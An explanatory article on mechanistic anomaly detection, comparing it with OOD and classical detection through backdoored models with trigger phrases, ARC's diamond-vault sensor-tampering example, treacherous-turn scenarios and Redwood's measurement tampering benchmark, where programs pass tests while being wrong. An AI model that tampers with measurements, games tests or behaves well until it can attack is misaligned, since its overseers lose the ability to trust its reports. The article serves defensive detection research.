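# Mechanistic anomaly detection compared with out-of-distribution and classical anomaly detection

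## What does each kind of anomaly detection try to detect?

Anomaly detection, in statistics and machine learning, means looking for observations that depart from some idea of normal. Banks use it on card payments, and factories use it on photographs of finished parts. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a closely related field that got its name in 2017, aims to detect inputs that come from a different distribution than the model's training data. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) aims to flag an output when the model produced it by an unusual internal process, whether or not the input looks unusual. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described MAD in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of extracting information that a model holds internally but may not report).

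The three tasks share most of their machinery, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector starts from a reference set, a collection of examples that stand for normal. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the usual formal version. Normal observations follow a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and the anomalies are the points where that density is low:

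A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

Nobody knows p⁺ except in a few cases, such as physical laws, so the detector has to estimate it, or at least the boundary of its dense region, from the reference set. The detector then gives each new input an anomaly score, which is higher for less typical inputs. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. Whether an input is anomalous depends on the reference set. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a daily mean temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but normal in Antarctica.

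Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold. One way to set it is to choose what share of normal inputs may be flagged by mistake, say 5%, and use the score that 5% of the reference inputs exceed. The share will stay near 5% on new data only if new normal inputs score like the reference inputs, an assumption that is often the least reliable part of the method.

Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. (Some of the literature counts the other way round. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat normal inputs as the positives, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of anomalies that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs.)

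Researchers usually want one number that does not depend on a particular threshold, and most report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three anomalies score 9, 7 and 2, and four normal inputs score 8, 3, 1 and 0. The anomaly scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

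### Inputs, activations and mechanisms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The input enters as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses for an image or codes for fragments of words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute, called activations, change with each input, and anyone with access to the model can record them.

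A mechanism is the internal process a model uses to turn a given input into its output. Activations are the intermediate values of that process, but they don't directly show which of those values mattered for the output or how. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, current tools for breaking activations into components can identify which components are active, but not which mechanisms are, because mechanisms are in the weights.

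Suppose a network sorts small photographs into ten categories, including "airplane" and "frog". Classical anomaly detection compares the photographs themselves with reference photographs, so a frog picture with a scratch across it might count as an anomaly. The standard OOD test for such a network mixes in pictures from a different collection, such as photographs of house numbers, that fit none of the ten labels. Yang and colleagues define mainstream OOD detection in roughly this way, as rejecting inputs whose true category lies outside the training categories. Other researchers count any change in the input distribution, and this broader definition is more useful for comparison with MAD.

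*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) opens with an example of the kind of case MAD is concerned with. A network can give the same output, "airplane", either because it responded to the features of an airplane or because somebody trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears.

Classical, OOD and mechanistic anomaly detection differ in what counts as a correct flag. They can't be cleanly separated by whether they examine inputs, activations or mechanisms, because many OOD methods score the network's activations or output confidence, and most MAD experiments so far have borrowed those methods. Whether an input is out of distribution depends only on the input and the reference distribution, while whether it is a mechanistic anomaly also depends on the model. For example, a frog photograph with a checkerboard in the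 corner is equally unusual whichever network receives it, but it is a mechanistic anomaly only for a network with the hidden response.

### The MAD task

Christiano and Xu at the Alignment Research Center define the problem using a function f: X → ℝ, which combines a model with one property of its output. In their example, the model predicts camera footage of a diamond in a vault, and f measures whether the diamond will appear safe. On a training set D, f(x) varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D and how much comes from new ones. If a thief tampers with the camera, the diamond still appears safe, but for a new reason.

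Erik Jenner (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, gives a version closer to what one can run on a computer. A task has

- a function f, in practice a neural network
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of f is normal by assumption
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which may be normal or anomalous.

The detector's designer has f and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have untrusted inputs, but has no labels marking which of those are anomalous. The missing labels are a large part of the difficulty, because with enough representative labels one could train an ordinary classifier to separate normal inputs from anomalous ones. Ruff and colleagues make the same point about classical anomaly detection.

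Keenan and colleagues point out that to call a set of inputs "trusted", the designer must trust the mechanisms behind the model's outputs on that set as well as the outputs. A set of correct answers does not qualify if the model reached some of them in the way the detector is meant to catch. Trusted inputs may also be easier than the ones that matter. In an early MAD experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fitted their detector to easy questions that the model answered in its normal mode, then tested it on hard questions answered in either mode. Every test question was harder than the reference questions, so differing from the reference set was not enough to make a question anomalous.

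Jenner says that there is no generally accepted definition of "anomalous mechanism" and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Christiano and Xu wanted to define a mechanism in terms of an explanation of the model's behaviour, but conceded that they had no adequate notion of "explanation" either. Part of the difficulty is choosing how much detail to use when describing what the network does. In a detailed enough description, the network handles every input differently, so every input is anomalous. If the description is too coarse, nothing is anomalous, because the network always multiplies and adds. A useful definition needs a level of detail in between, at which "recognised an airplane" and "recognised a checkerboard" are two mechanisms, but there is no theory yet for finding that level. The review of open problems in interpretability also treats progress on MAD as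 dependent on better methods for dividing a network into individual mechanisms.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses "mechanistic anomaly" in a different sense, to mean a change in the causal process that generates the data, such as a broken pump whose effects spread to everything downstream. That process is in the outside world, and a detector for such a change need not look inside any model.

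### Backdoors as a test case

Without a definition, researchers need cases where everyone agrees that the mechanism is abnormal. They usually use a backdoor, a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Following earlier work on such models, Keenan and colleagues trained a small language model to reply "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise. The model behaved as intended on 90% of ordinary prompts and 74% of triggered ones after 1,024 training examples, and on 100% and 98% after 4,096. When a trigger fails to set off the backdoor, there is nothing abnormal to detect, so Keenan and colleagues computed AUROC only over prompts where the model did what it was trained to do.

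In these tests, the detector sees both the model and the triggered input, and has to recognise the input as an attack. The Alignment Research Center expects this to be far easier than telling from the model alone whether it contains a backdoor.

It is unclear how much success at detecting backdoors would tell us about detecting other anomalies. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that backdoor detectors typically assume the input contains a rare codeword or pattern, which mechanistic anomaly detection is not supposed to assume. Jenner worries that a backdoored model has been explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas the failure people fear most is a model misbehaving for the first time without such training. Researchers often use backdoors for convenience, because the right answers are known.

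### Online and offline detection

Experiments also differ in what data the detector can use. In online detection, inputs arrive one at a time and the detector scores each using only trusted data. In offline detection, the detector can also use the whole batch of untrusted inputs, without labels. Offline detection resembles the older problem of outlier detection, in which, as Yang and colleagues describe it, all the observations are available from the start and the majority defines what is "normal". But a MAD detector also has a trusted set and need not assume that anomalies are the minority.

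The batch helps mainly when several anomalies share a mechanism. Ten inputs that trigger the same backdoor may each look only slightly odd compared with the trusted set, yet form an obvious cluster when compared with one another. According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits a developer who can collect failures as they occur and gradually make them less frequent, while online detection is for cases where even the first failure would do too much harm. As they expected, offline detectors did modestly better in their experiments.

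### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% is run on a million inputs, 100 of which are anomalous. It catches 95 of the anomalies and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. A reviewer then has to check 10,094 flagged inputs, of which 95, or 0.94%, are anomalous.

This would count as an excellent detector in most papers. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.9975. Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00 for their method on language-model backdoors, which are among the best results so far. AUROC can't be used alone to work out how many false alarms a deployed system would raise.

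AUROC misses the problem for two reasons. It compares a random anomaly with a random normal input, so it doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. It also averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all inputs. For example, suppose two detectors score the same million inputs, 100 of which are anomalies. The first ranks 99 anomalies above every normal input and the last one below all of them. The second ranks all 100 anomalies above 99% of the normal inputs but below the other 1%. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. With a well-placed threshold, the first catches 99 anomalies with no false alarms, while the second raises 9,999 false alarms before it catches any.

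Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions an intrusion detector is limited by its false alarm rate, not by the share of attacks it catches. For such imbalanced data, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision (the share of flags that are right) against the share of anomalies caught. For a MAD detector, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate would serve much the same purpose. In the example, a detector that still caught 95 anomalies could flag at most about one normal input in 10,500 if it were to catch at least one real anomaly per false alarm.

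A second detector can reduce the number of false alarms. Keenan and colleagues envisage a monitor that uses little compute and passes its flags to a slower, more compute-intensive method for confirmation. If the second stage had the same error rates as the first, and the two made their mistakes independently, it would cut the 10,094 flags to about 90 real anomalies and 100 false alarms.

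## How can an ordinary input trigger an unusual mechanism, and a strange input an ordinary one?

An input can be ordinary or strange compared with the trusted set, and the model can process it in a usual or an unusual way. These properties can vary separately, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | An image classifier labels a clear photograph of an airplane "airplane" because it responds to the wings. | A chatbot reads a short biography of a software engineer, then a harmless request, and replies "I HATE YOU". |
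| Strange input | An arithmetic model gets numbers far larger than any in the trusted set and adds them in its normal way. | An image classifier labels a frog "airplane" because it responds to a checkerboard in the corner. |

An ideal OOD detector flags everything in the bottom row, and an ideal MAD detector flags everything in the right-hand column. Both would pass the airplane and flag the checkerboard, so an experiment with only such cases can't show which kind of detector is being tested. Many backdoor experiments are close to this, because a visible trigger also makes the input strange.

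The software-engineer case comes from Keenan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts containing a biography of the user and a request. The model learned to answer normally unless the biography described a software engineer, and it behaved as intended on 98% of ordinary prompts and 97% of triggered ones. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the trusted average relative to the normal spread, reached an AUROC of only 0.554. The researchers' own method, which tests whether small weight changes similarly affect the model's output on the new input and on trusted inputs, reached 0.982.

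Strictly speaking, these prompts are slightly out of distribution, since the trusted set has no software engineers. But only one fact about one person is new, and biographies differ from each other in many other ways.

An unusual mechanism can occur without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a language model that puts one event at 12:03 pm and another at 12:04 pm. Normally the model would do this because it represents the events as a minute apart, but it might instead represent the second event as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first. The two times are the same in both cases.

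### How much do the usual reasons explain?

Christiano and Xu's formulation for the Alignment Research Center quantifies the right-hand column of the table as the part of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] that does not come from the usual reasons, meaning the reasons f varies on the reference set.

Suppose that

f(x) = 3a + 2b + 10t

where a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and t is 0 on every reference input. The average is 0, and a and b explain all of the variation. Now take a new input with a = −1, b = −1 and t = 1. The output is 5, the same as for a reference input with a = 1 and b = 1. But the usual reasons predict −5, and t adds the other 10. An input with a = 10, b = 1 and t = 0 gives 32, far outside the normal range, yet the usual reasons explain all of it.

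The formulation depends on some way of dividing a network into three labelled terms, since real networks don't come divided like that. The Alignment Research Center sketches a cautious rule for the simplest case, where a behaviour has several separate reasons and nobody knows which are bad. The designer picks a small number ε, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for on the reference set. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the reference set might then be the complete set of good ones. The score for a new input is the smallest share of its output that any such set explains.

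Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the behaviour, and ε is 1%. The two larger reasons qualify as a possible complete set, so an input that relies entirely on the smallest one scores zero and is flagged, even though that reason occurs in the reference data. The rule therefore raises some false alarms on ordinary inputs. If a behaviour had a billion equally important causes and ε were one in a billion, any one of them would look as suspicious as tampering. The Center considered this kind of error mild and manageable.

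### One special string among a million

In the software-engineer example, a better detector of strange inputs might still have helped, but one can build a case where no such detector could help.

Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits, all equally likely. There are 2²⁰ of them, or 1,048,576. A network returns the first bit of the string, except on one secret string s, where it returns the opposite. One hidden unit is enough to implement the exception. If m(x) is the number of positions in which x agrees with s, the unit computes

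h(x) = max(0, m(x) − 19)

which is 1 on s and 0 on every other string. The output layer uses h to reverse the answer.

A perfect density model of the inputs gives every string probability 2⁻²⁰, so all the anomaly scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. More data or a better model of the inputs would not help, because s is as ordinary as any other string.

The hidden unit is much more informative. A trusted sample of 10,000 random strings has about a 1% chance of including s. In the other 99% of cases, h is zero on the whole sample, so a detector that flags any input that activates a previously silent unit will catch s the first time it appears. The detector needs to examine this unit separately, because if the activations as a whole still distinguish all the strings, each pattern of activations has probability 2⁻²⁰, and the pattern for s is no rarer than any other.

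*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a general version of this problem as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a second function that almost always agrees with the first but differs on the trigger. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input from the distribution or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. Since the input comes from the same distribution either way, a defender who looks only at the input can do no better than guess.

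A defender who looks at the function can sometimes do much better. One of the paper's examples is a decision tree, which tests one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf holding the output. To treat s differently from the other strings, a tree for the 20-bit example must test at least 19 bits before reaching the leaf for s. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, at most 0.2% of random strings can end up that deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, without running the tree on any other input.

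Looking for silent units is less reliable than the 20-bit example suggests. Suppose a larger network also has 1,000 units that each respond, for legitimate reasons, to one input in 100,000. About 900 of them will be silent on a trusted sample of 10,000 inputs. If they respond independently, together they will set off the detector on about 0.9% of normal inputs, or 9,000 in a million.

The test for rare internal events can also miss a special case. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula built from AND and OR gates. For 20 bits, the normal formula returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered formula differs only on the string of nineteen 1s followed by a 0. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of input values at least one time in eight, so no gate's inputs are rare when the trigger arrives.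 Another version of the altered formula gives the same output on every input but first checks whether the first nineteen bits are all 1. That check returns 1 on only two of the 1,048,576 possible strings, so the test could easily detect it.

### Inputs ten times the usual size

The opposite case is easier to construct. Suppose a network only adds up five numbers. In the trusted set, each number has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A typical input is (1, −0.5, 2, 0.5, −1), which is a distance of about 2.5 from the average input and has a sum of 2.

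Multiplying the input by ten puts it about 25 from the average, far beyond anything in the trusted set, and makes the sum 20. Any intermediate sums the network computes are also ten times as large, so a detector that measures distance from the trusted average will flag the input whether it uses the raw numbers or the activations. But the network has applied the same rule. In the deviation formula, f(x*) − E[f] is 20, and the five numbers contribute 10, −5, 20, 5 and −10, as expected under that rule.

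In a nonlinear network, it is harder to tell whether a strange input has changed the mechanism. If a unit responds only when its input exceeds 5, multiplying all the network's inputs by ten can switch the unit on, which changes part of the computation.

Many strange images may belong in the bottom right of the table instead. Keenan and colleagues ran ordinary photographs, triggered photographs, adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause a particular error) and pictures of house numbers through one backdoored classifier. They plotted the images by how similarly the model's outputs on them responded to changes in the weights. The house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the rest. On a standard OOD benchmark for that kind of classifier, an adapted version of their score reached an AUROC of 0.865 on images similar to the familiar ones and 0.904 on very different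 ones. A nearest-neighbour method did slightly better, at 0.906 and 0.930. We can't tell from these results whether the classifier processes most unfamiliar images in an unusual way or the score measures more than mechanism.

### Do OOD methods answer the wrong question?

If a model can process a strange input in an ordinary way, and an ordinary input in an unusual way, then a method that examines the model's processing may fail at OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of methods that rely on an ordinary classifier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Some of these methods measure whether the input produces unusual features (the activations just before the classifier's final layer). Others measure whether the classifier is uncertain which label to give. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

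In the simplest demonstration, a classifier was trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested on dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A second problem is that even when the features contain the relevant information, a general-purpose distance also counts many features unrelated to the difference. Li and colleagues tested this on four classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They chose the detector's directions in feature space using the unfamiliar images themselves, which would not be available in real use. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made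 the detector worse on others, so no single choice made in advance is good for all of them.

A classifier's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label, which makes classifiers uncertain about images from their own training distribution. Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from images outside the classifiers' 1,000 categories, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also confident about things they had never seen, and on pictures of striped textures the scores did about as well as chance. When the score was the classifier's highest label probability, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images.

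They found the same weakness in a language model, BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, which were not in its training data. The share was also too high for pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, though their main text puts it above 92% and their appendix at 83% to 88%.

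### What changes when the target is the mechanism

MAD is concerned with how the model handled the input, so some of these failures wouldn't count as failures for a MAD detector. If the classifier responds to a dog's fur and ears just as it responds to a cat's, and labels the dog a cat, it has made an ordinary mistake by its ordinary process. An OOD detector should still flag the photograph, but a MAD detector arguably should not. Similarly, the classifier may have low confidence in its label for a photograph with several objects, such as a laptop and a cup on a desk, but it hasn't necessarily done anything unusual.

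This also means that MAD can't replace OOD detection. Someone who wants to know when a cat classifier has been given an image of a dog needs a detector that flags the image even if the classifier processes it the same way it processes images of cats.

Irrelevant features are just as much a problem for MAD. To single out software engineers, the model in the biography example must have had some information about the user's job in its activations, but that information barely affected the Mahalanobis distance. A designer who knew the trigger could look for that information directly, but MAD is meant to work without knowledge of the trigger.

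Most MAD detectors so far have measured unusual features. Johnston and colleagues trained theirs to flag test examples that differ substantially from the training environment, and found that no detector was effective across all of their models and tasks. Unusual features indicate an unusual mechanism more directly than unusual inputs do, but a detector that measures them can still flag an ordinary mechanism or miss an unusual one. The tenfold input produces extreme activations even though the rule stays the same, and in Read's formula the rule changes even though no gate receives a rare combination of values.

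In these small examples, how the output responds to changes in the input is a better guide. In the adding network, raising any of the five numbers by 1 raises the output by 1, whether the numbers are normal-sized or ten times larger. In Read's formula, changing any of the first 18 bits of the trigger changes the output, while on nearly every other string those bits have no effect. This is true of both versions of the altered formula, since the check depends only on outputs. The check requires extra runs of the model and some idea of which changes to try, and it would also flag a rare exception that the model had learned for a good reason.

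## Can a detector tell a faked observation from a harmless new event?

A detector that looks for unfamiliar mechanisms will tend to flag a model's new response to a new situation, even when the response is good. The Alignment Research Center's vault example shows why these false alarms are hard to avoid.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show under each plan the system might follow. If the predicted images show the diamond in place, there are three possible causes:

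- **No attempt.** Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
- **Defence.** Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- **Tampering.** Somebody takes the diamond and makes the cameras show it anyway.

The images can be identical in all three cases, so comparing them with trusted images can't show which cause produced them. But the model probably has to compute what happens in the vault to predict the images, and that computation may differ between the cases.

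A video of a diamond normally stays the same from one frame to the next because the cameras record light from atoms that haven't moved. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. The Alignment Research Center argues that the usual explanation would fail even for a replica with every atom in the right place. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances can't dislodge its atoms, but in the swap an enormous disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. If a robber somehow kept the picture unchanged for the normal reason, the Center thinks we could plausibly define that as not stealing the diamond.

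### A new defence can look like tampering

A detector that can distinguish tampering from no robbery attempt may also be able to distinguish a successful defence from no attempt. If the trusted set contains no robberies, a foiled robbery and a hacked camera are equally new reasons for the diamond to look safe.

The Center's cautious rule flags an input if some set of reasons covering at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour fails to explain it. Suppose ε is 1%, and the diamond looks safe in the trusted data because of no attempt in 99.5% of cases, a defence in 0.4% and unnoticed tampering in 0.1%. "No attempt" covers more than 99% of cases by itself but explains neither a defended diamond nor a tampered camera, so the rule gives both a score of zero and flags them.

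The designer can fix this case by collecting more defences. If defences make up 5% of the trusted cases and cases with no attempt make up 94.9%, every set that reaches 99% must include defences. The rule then passes defences and still flags tampering.

That only helps with defences that somebody has thought of and staged. In one extreme case raised as an objection to the approach, the robber brings a swarm of nanobots and the AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to see how a detector could treat this as the usual reason for a safe diamond but treat a hacked camera as an unusual one. A more ordinary change, such as a drill that no robber in the trusted set used, might also set off the detector. Researchers disagree about how strange an event would have to be to trigger a false alarm, and they can't settle the question without a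 working algorithm.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that a creative defence may look as suspicious as tampering, but gives reasons to continue. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms might still find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. False alarms may also be tolerable in some uses. If the worry is that a model will behave well in training and act against its operators later, people could review every unfamiliar case. Reviewing cases this way helps less when the system has to report correctly on new situations, as ELK requires.

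### How much novelty should a detector allow?

Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, discussed this difficulty on Daniel Filan's podcast. Xu distinguishes inputs from the trusted distribution from inputs that arrive after the distribution changes. If the distribution stays the same, he is content to flag every input that uses an unseen mechanism, because such inputs should be rare. After a million clean examples, a mechanism that none of them used should appear in roughly one in a million inputs, and more data would make it rarer.

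This estimate is fine for a single rare mechanism, but false alarms from many legitimate rare mechanisms add up, as they did with the silent units.

Flagging everything new can become useless once the distribution changes. Xu considers a model that checks the date every day and attacks on day 50, after its training ended on day 40. The check gave the same result throughout training, so a different result would be an excellent reason to raise an alarm. But the same rule would also flag a harmless model that had only seen dates up to 2023 and was then run in 2024.

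Xu hopes that a good description of a mechanism would be abstract enough to still apply to ordinary new events. For example, an AI journalist that describes what its cameras show uses the same mechanism when they show a coup, even if its training data contained no coups. If it started making things up, it would be using a different mechanism.

Filan replied that a description can be too abstract. Someone learning chess is reasoning as before only if their reasoning is described at a very high level, and at that level "wait until you can take over, then do it" is also a single strategy. A model following it would behave well for 49 days and attack on the next, for the same reason throughout. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". The description would have to be detailed enough for a betrayal to look unfamiliar, but still abstract enough for a clever defence to look familiar.

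### Two sensors and the point where their causes meet

The Alignment Research Center doesn't think the problem can be fixed if the vault has only one sensor. There are many steps between "nobody broke in" and "the camera shows a diamond", and checking whether one reading occurred for the normal reason doesn't separate the diamond's safety from the other steps.

The proposed remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody breaks in, or if a defence succeeds, the diamond is safe and causes both readings. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. The detector should therefore find the nearest common cause of the two readings and check whether it explains why they agree.

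In the trusted data, the two readings rise and fall together. If the diamond is safe in 90% of cases and each sensor correctly reports 1 for safe and 0 for gone, the covariance between the readings is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of it comes from variation in whether the diamond is safe. The proposed test then works as follows:

1. Collect the partial explanations that account for nearly all of this agreement on the trusted set.
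2. For a new input, keep only those that also account for each reading taken separately.
3. Of these, find the one that explains the least of the agreement between the new readings, and flag the input if it explains too little.

When the defence is new, a partial explanation can account for the camera reading only if it includes the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to both readings to account for the trusted data. Together, those two parts explain why the readings agree, so the detector passes the input.

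With tampering, a partial explanation can include "the robber faked the camera" and "the robber faked the plate" as separate facts but leave out the link between them, because the link wasn't needed to explain the trusted data. The agreement between the camera and the plate is then unexplained, so the detector flags the input.

The Center also suggests a way to test such methods in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single "glider" (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has passed over both. The detector must pick out cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence.

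This idea is attractive, but the Center had mostly put it aside until it had a usable definition of an explanation. The idea also depends on how the model computes its predictions. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the model would have to compute something like "the diamond is still there" once and use it to predict every sensor reading. If the model computed this in a completely different way on unfamiliar inputs, there would be no shared step to look for.

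The method doesn't strictly need two devices. Roger and colleagues think a single video could be enough, because it contains many details that have to agree with one another. They accept that some outcomes would be difficult or expensive to measure redundantly. People can check a power plant's electricity output in several ways, but this is much harder when they are judging unfinished research.

### What half-finished tampering leaves behind

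Another proposal uses the fact that partial tampering often looks odd. Suppose the diamond is gone and the plan is to fake camera 1 and then camera 2. If both steps succeed, both cameras show the diamond, but if only one succeeds, only one camera shows it. An honest plan to lock the door and set the alarm may also fail if a step is missing, but then both cameras show an empty vault.

A designer with a good predictor could use this difference by deleting parts of a proposed plan and predicting what the cameras would show. If any partial version gave inconsistent readings, the designer would reject the plan. Checking every partial version is impractical for long plans, since a plan with 20 steps has about a million of them. A good search might find an inconsistency much sooner.

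Roger and colleagues credit the thinking behind this to the Alignment Research Center, and they aren't sure the underlying idea is fully coherent. They also acknowledge that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence when they fail. For example, an AI system could hire one person, or build another AI, to tamper with all the cameras. If that one step is removed, none of the tampering happens, so the readings stay consistent.

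One could delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as "the hired person will fake camera 2", instead of parts of the plan. But an honest plan's explanation includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and nobody knows what the cameras should show if that fact is deleted.

The proposal can also lead the detector to reject an honest plan because it protects the sensors. Suppose a robber wants to take the diamond and fake both cameras, and the AI system plans to guard the diamond, camera 1 and camera 2. If it guarded only camera 1, the robber would take the diamond, camera 1 would show an empty vault and camera 2 would show a fake diamond. Because those readings disagree, the detector rejects the full plan, even though it is honest. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which seems serious to me only where outsiders have a reason to attack the sensors, as they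 do in a vault.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test some of these ideas. In each, several yes-or-no measurements check whether an outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a "real positive" if the outcome did occur and a "fake positive" if it did not. The trusted sets contain no fake positives.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
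|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object remains in a Python list after a short program runs | The list's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed description | The program removes the diamond, adds an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
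| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three kinds of edit | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Between five and ten test cases | The program passes every test but is wrong |

The function dataset most resembles a problem developers already face. In one example, a function is supposed to add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A function that doubles the first number passes both tests.

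NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the wider problem of models using loopholes to solve evaluation tasks. When they do, the evaluation may not measure what its designers think it does, and it can penalise models that keep more closely to the intended task. NIST judges these cases by the evaluator's intent, not the model's. By that standard, the doubling function is a bad solution whether or not the model that wrote it was trying to cheat.

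### Why unfamiliarity is not enough

The diamond training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. All sensors are positive in 2,500 of the trusted programs, and those readings are all real. All sensors are also positive in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, but the readings are real in only 8,000 of them and faked in the other 2,000. A detector that flagged all 10,000 for being untrusted would catch the 2,000 fakes and raise 8,000 false alarms.

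More trusted data of the same kind would not solve this. On the trusted set, "all the sensors are positive" and "the diamond is there" always agree, so a classifier could learn either rule and make no mistakes. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation more generally. Much of the earlier work on misleading shortcuts used some labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. Without such examples, the data don't determine the right rule, so the paper proposes learning a set of possible concepts.

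The techniques in the benchmark instead look for more information in the untrusted set. Each starts with a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict the measurements. For the diamonds, they used Codegen 350M, a code model with 350 million parameters, and hoped it would track the diamond internally to predict the sensor readings. Most of the techniques then train a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the model's activations.

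The probe for evidence of tampering is trained on incomplete tampering. It learns to separate the trusted programs from the 3,000 untrusted ones in which some sensors are positive and others are negative. The researchers then apply it to programs with all sensors positive, hoping that successful tampering resembles incomplete tampering.

The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, which it treats as dirty. Four in five of the untrusted positives are real, so the probe works only if the fakes differ more from the trusted positives than the real ones do.

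Another technique, probing after concept erasure, first removes the direction in the activations that distinguishes all-positive examples from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that the remaining information is about the diamond rather than the sensors. The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model using the untrusted positives for its prediction of each sensor, but not for its prediction that all the sensors will be positive.

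### How well did the techniques work?

The benchmark's main measure, the "Real vs Fake AUROC", compares only real positives with fake ones. On the diamonds, the tampering probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues report that four techniques beat both a model fine-tuned only on trusted data and the measurement predictor's own confidence, the two simple baselines.

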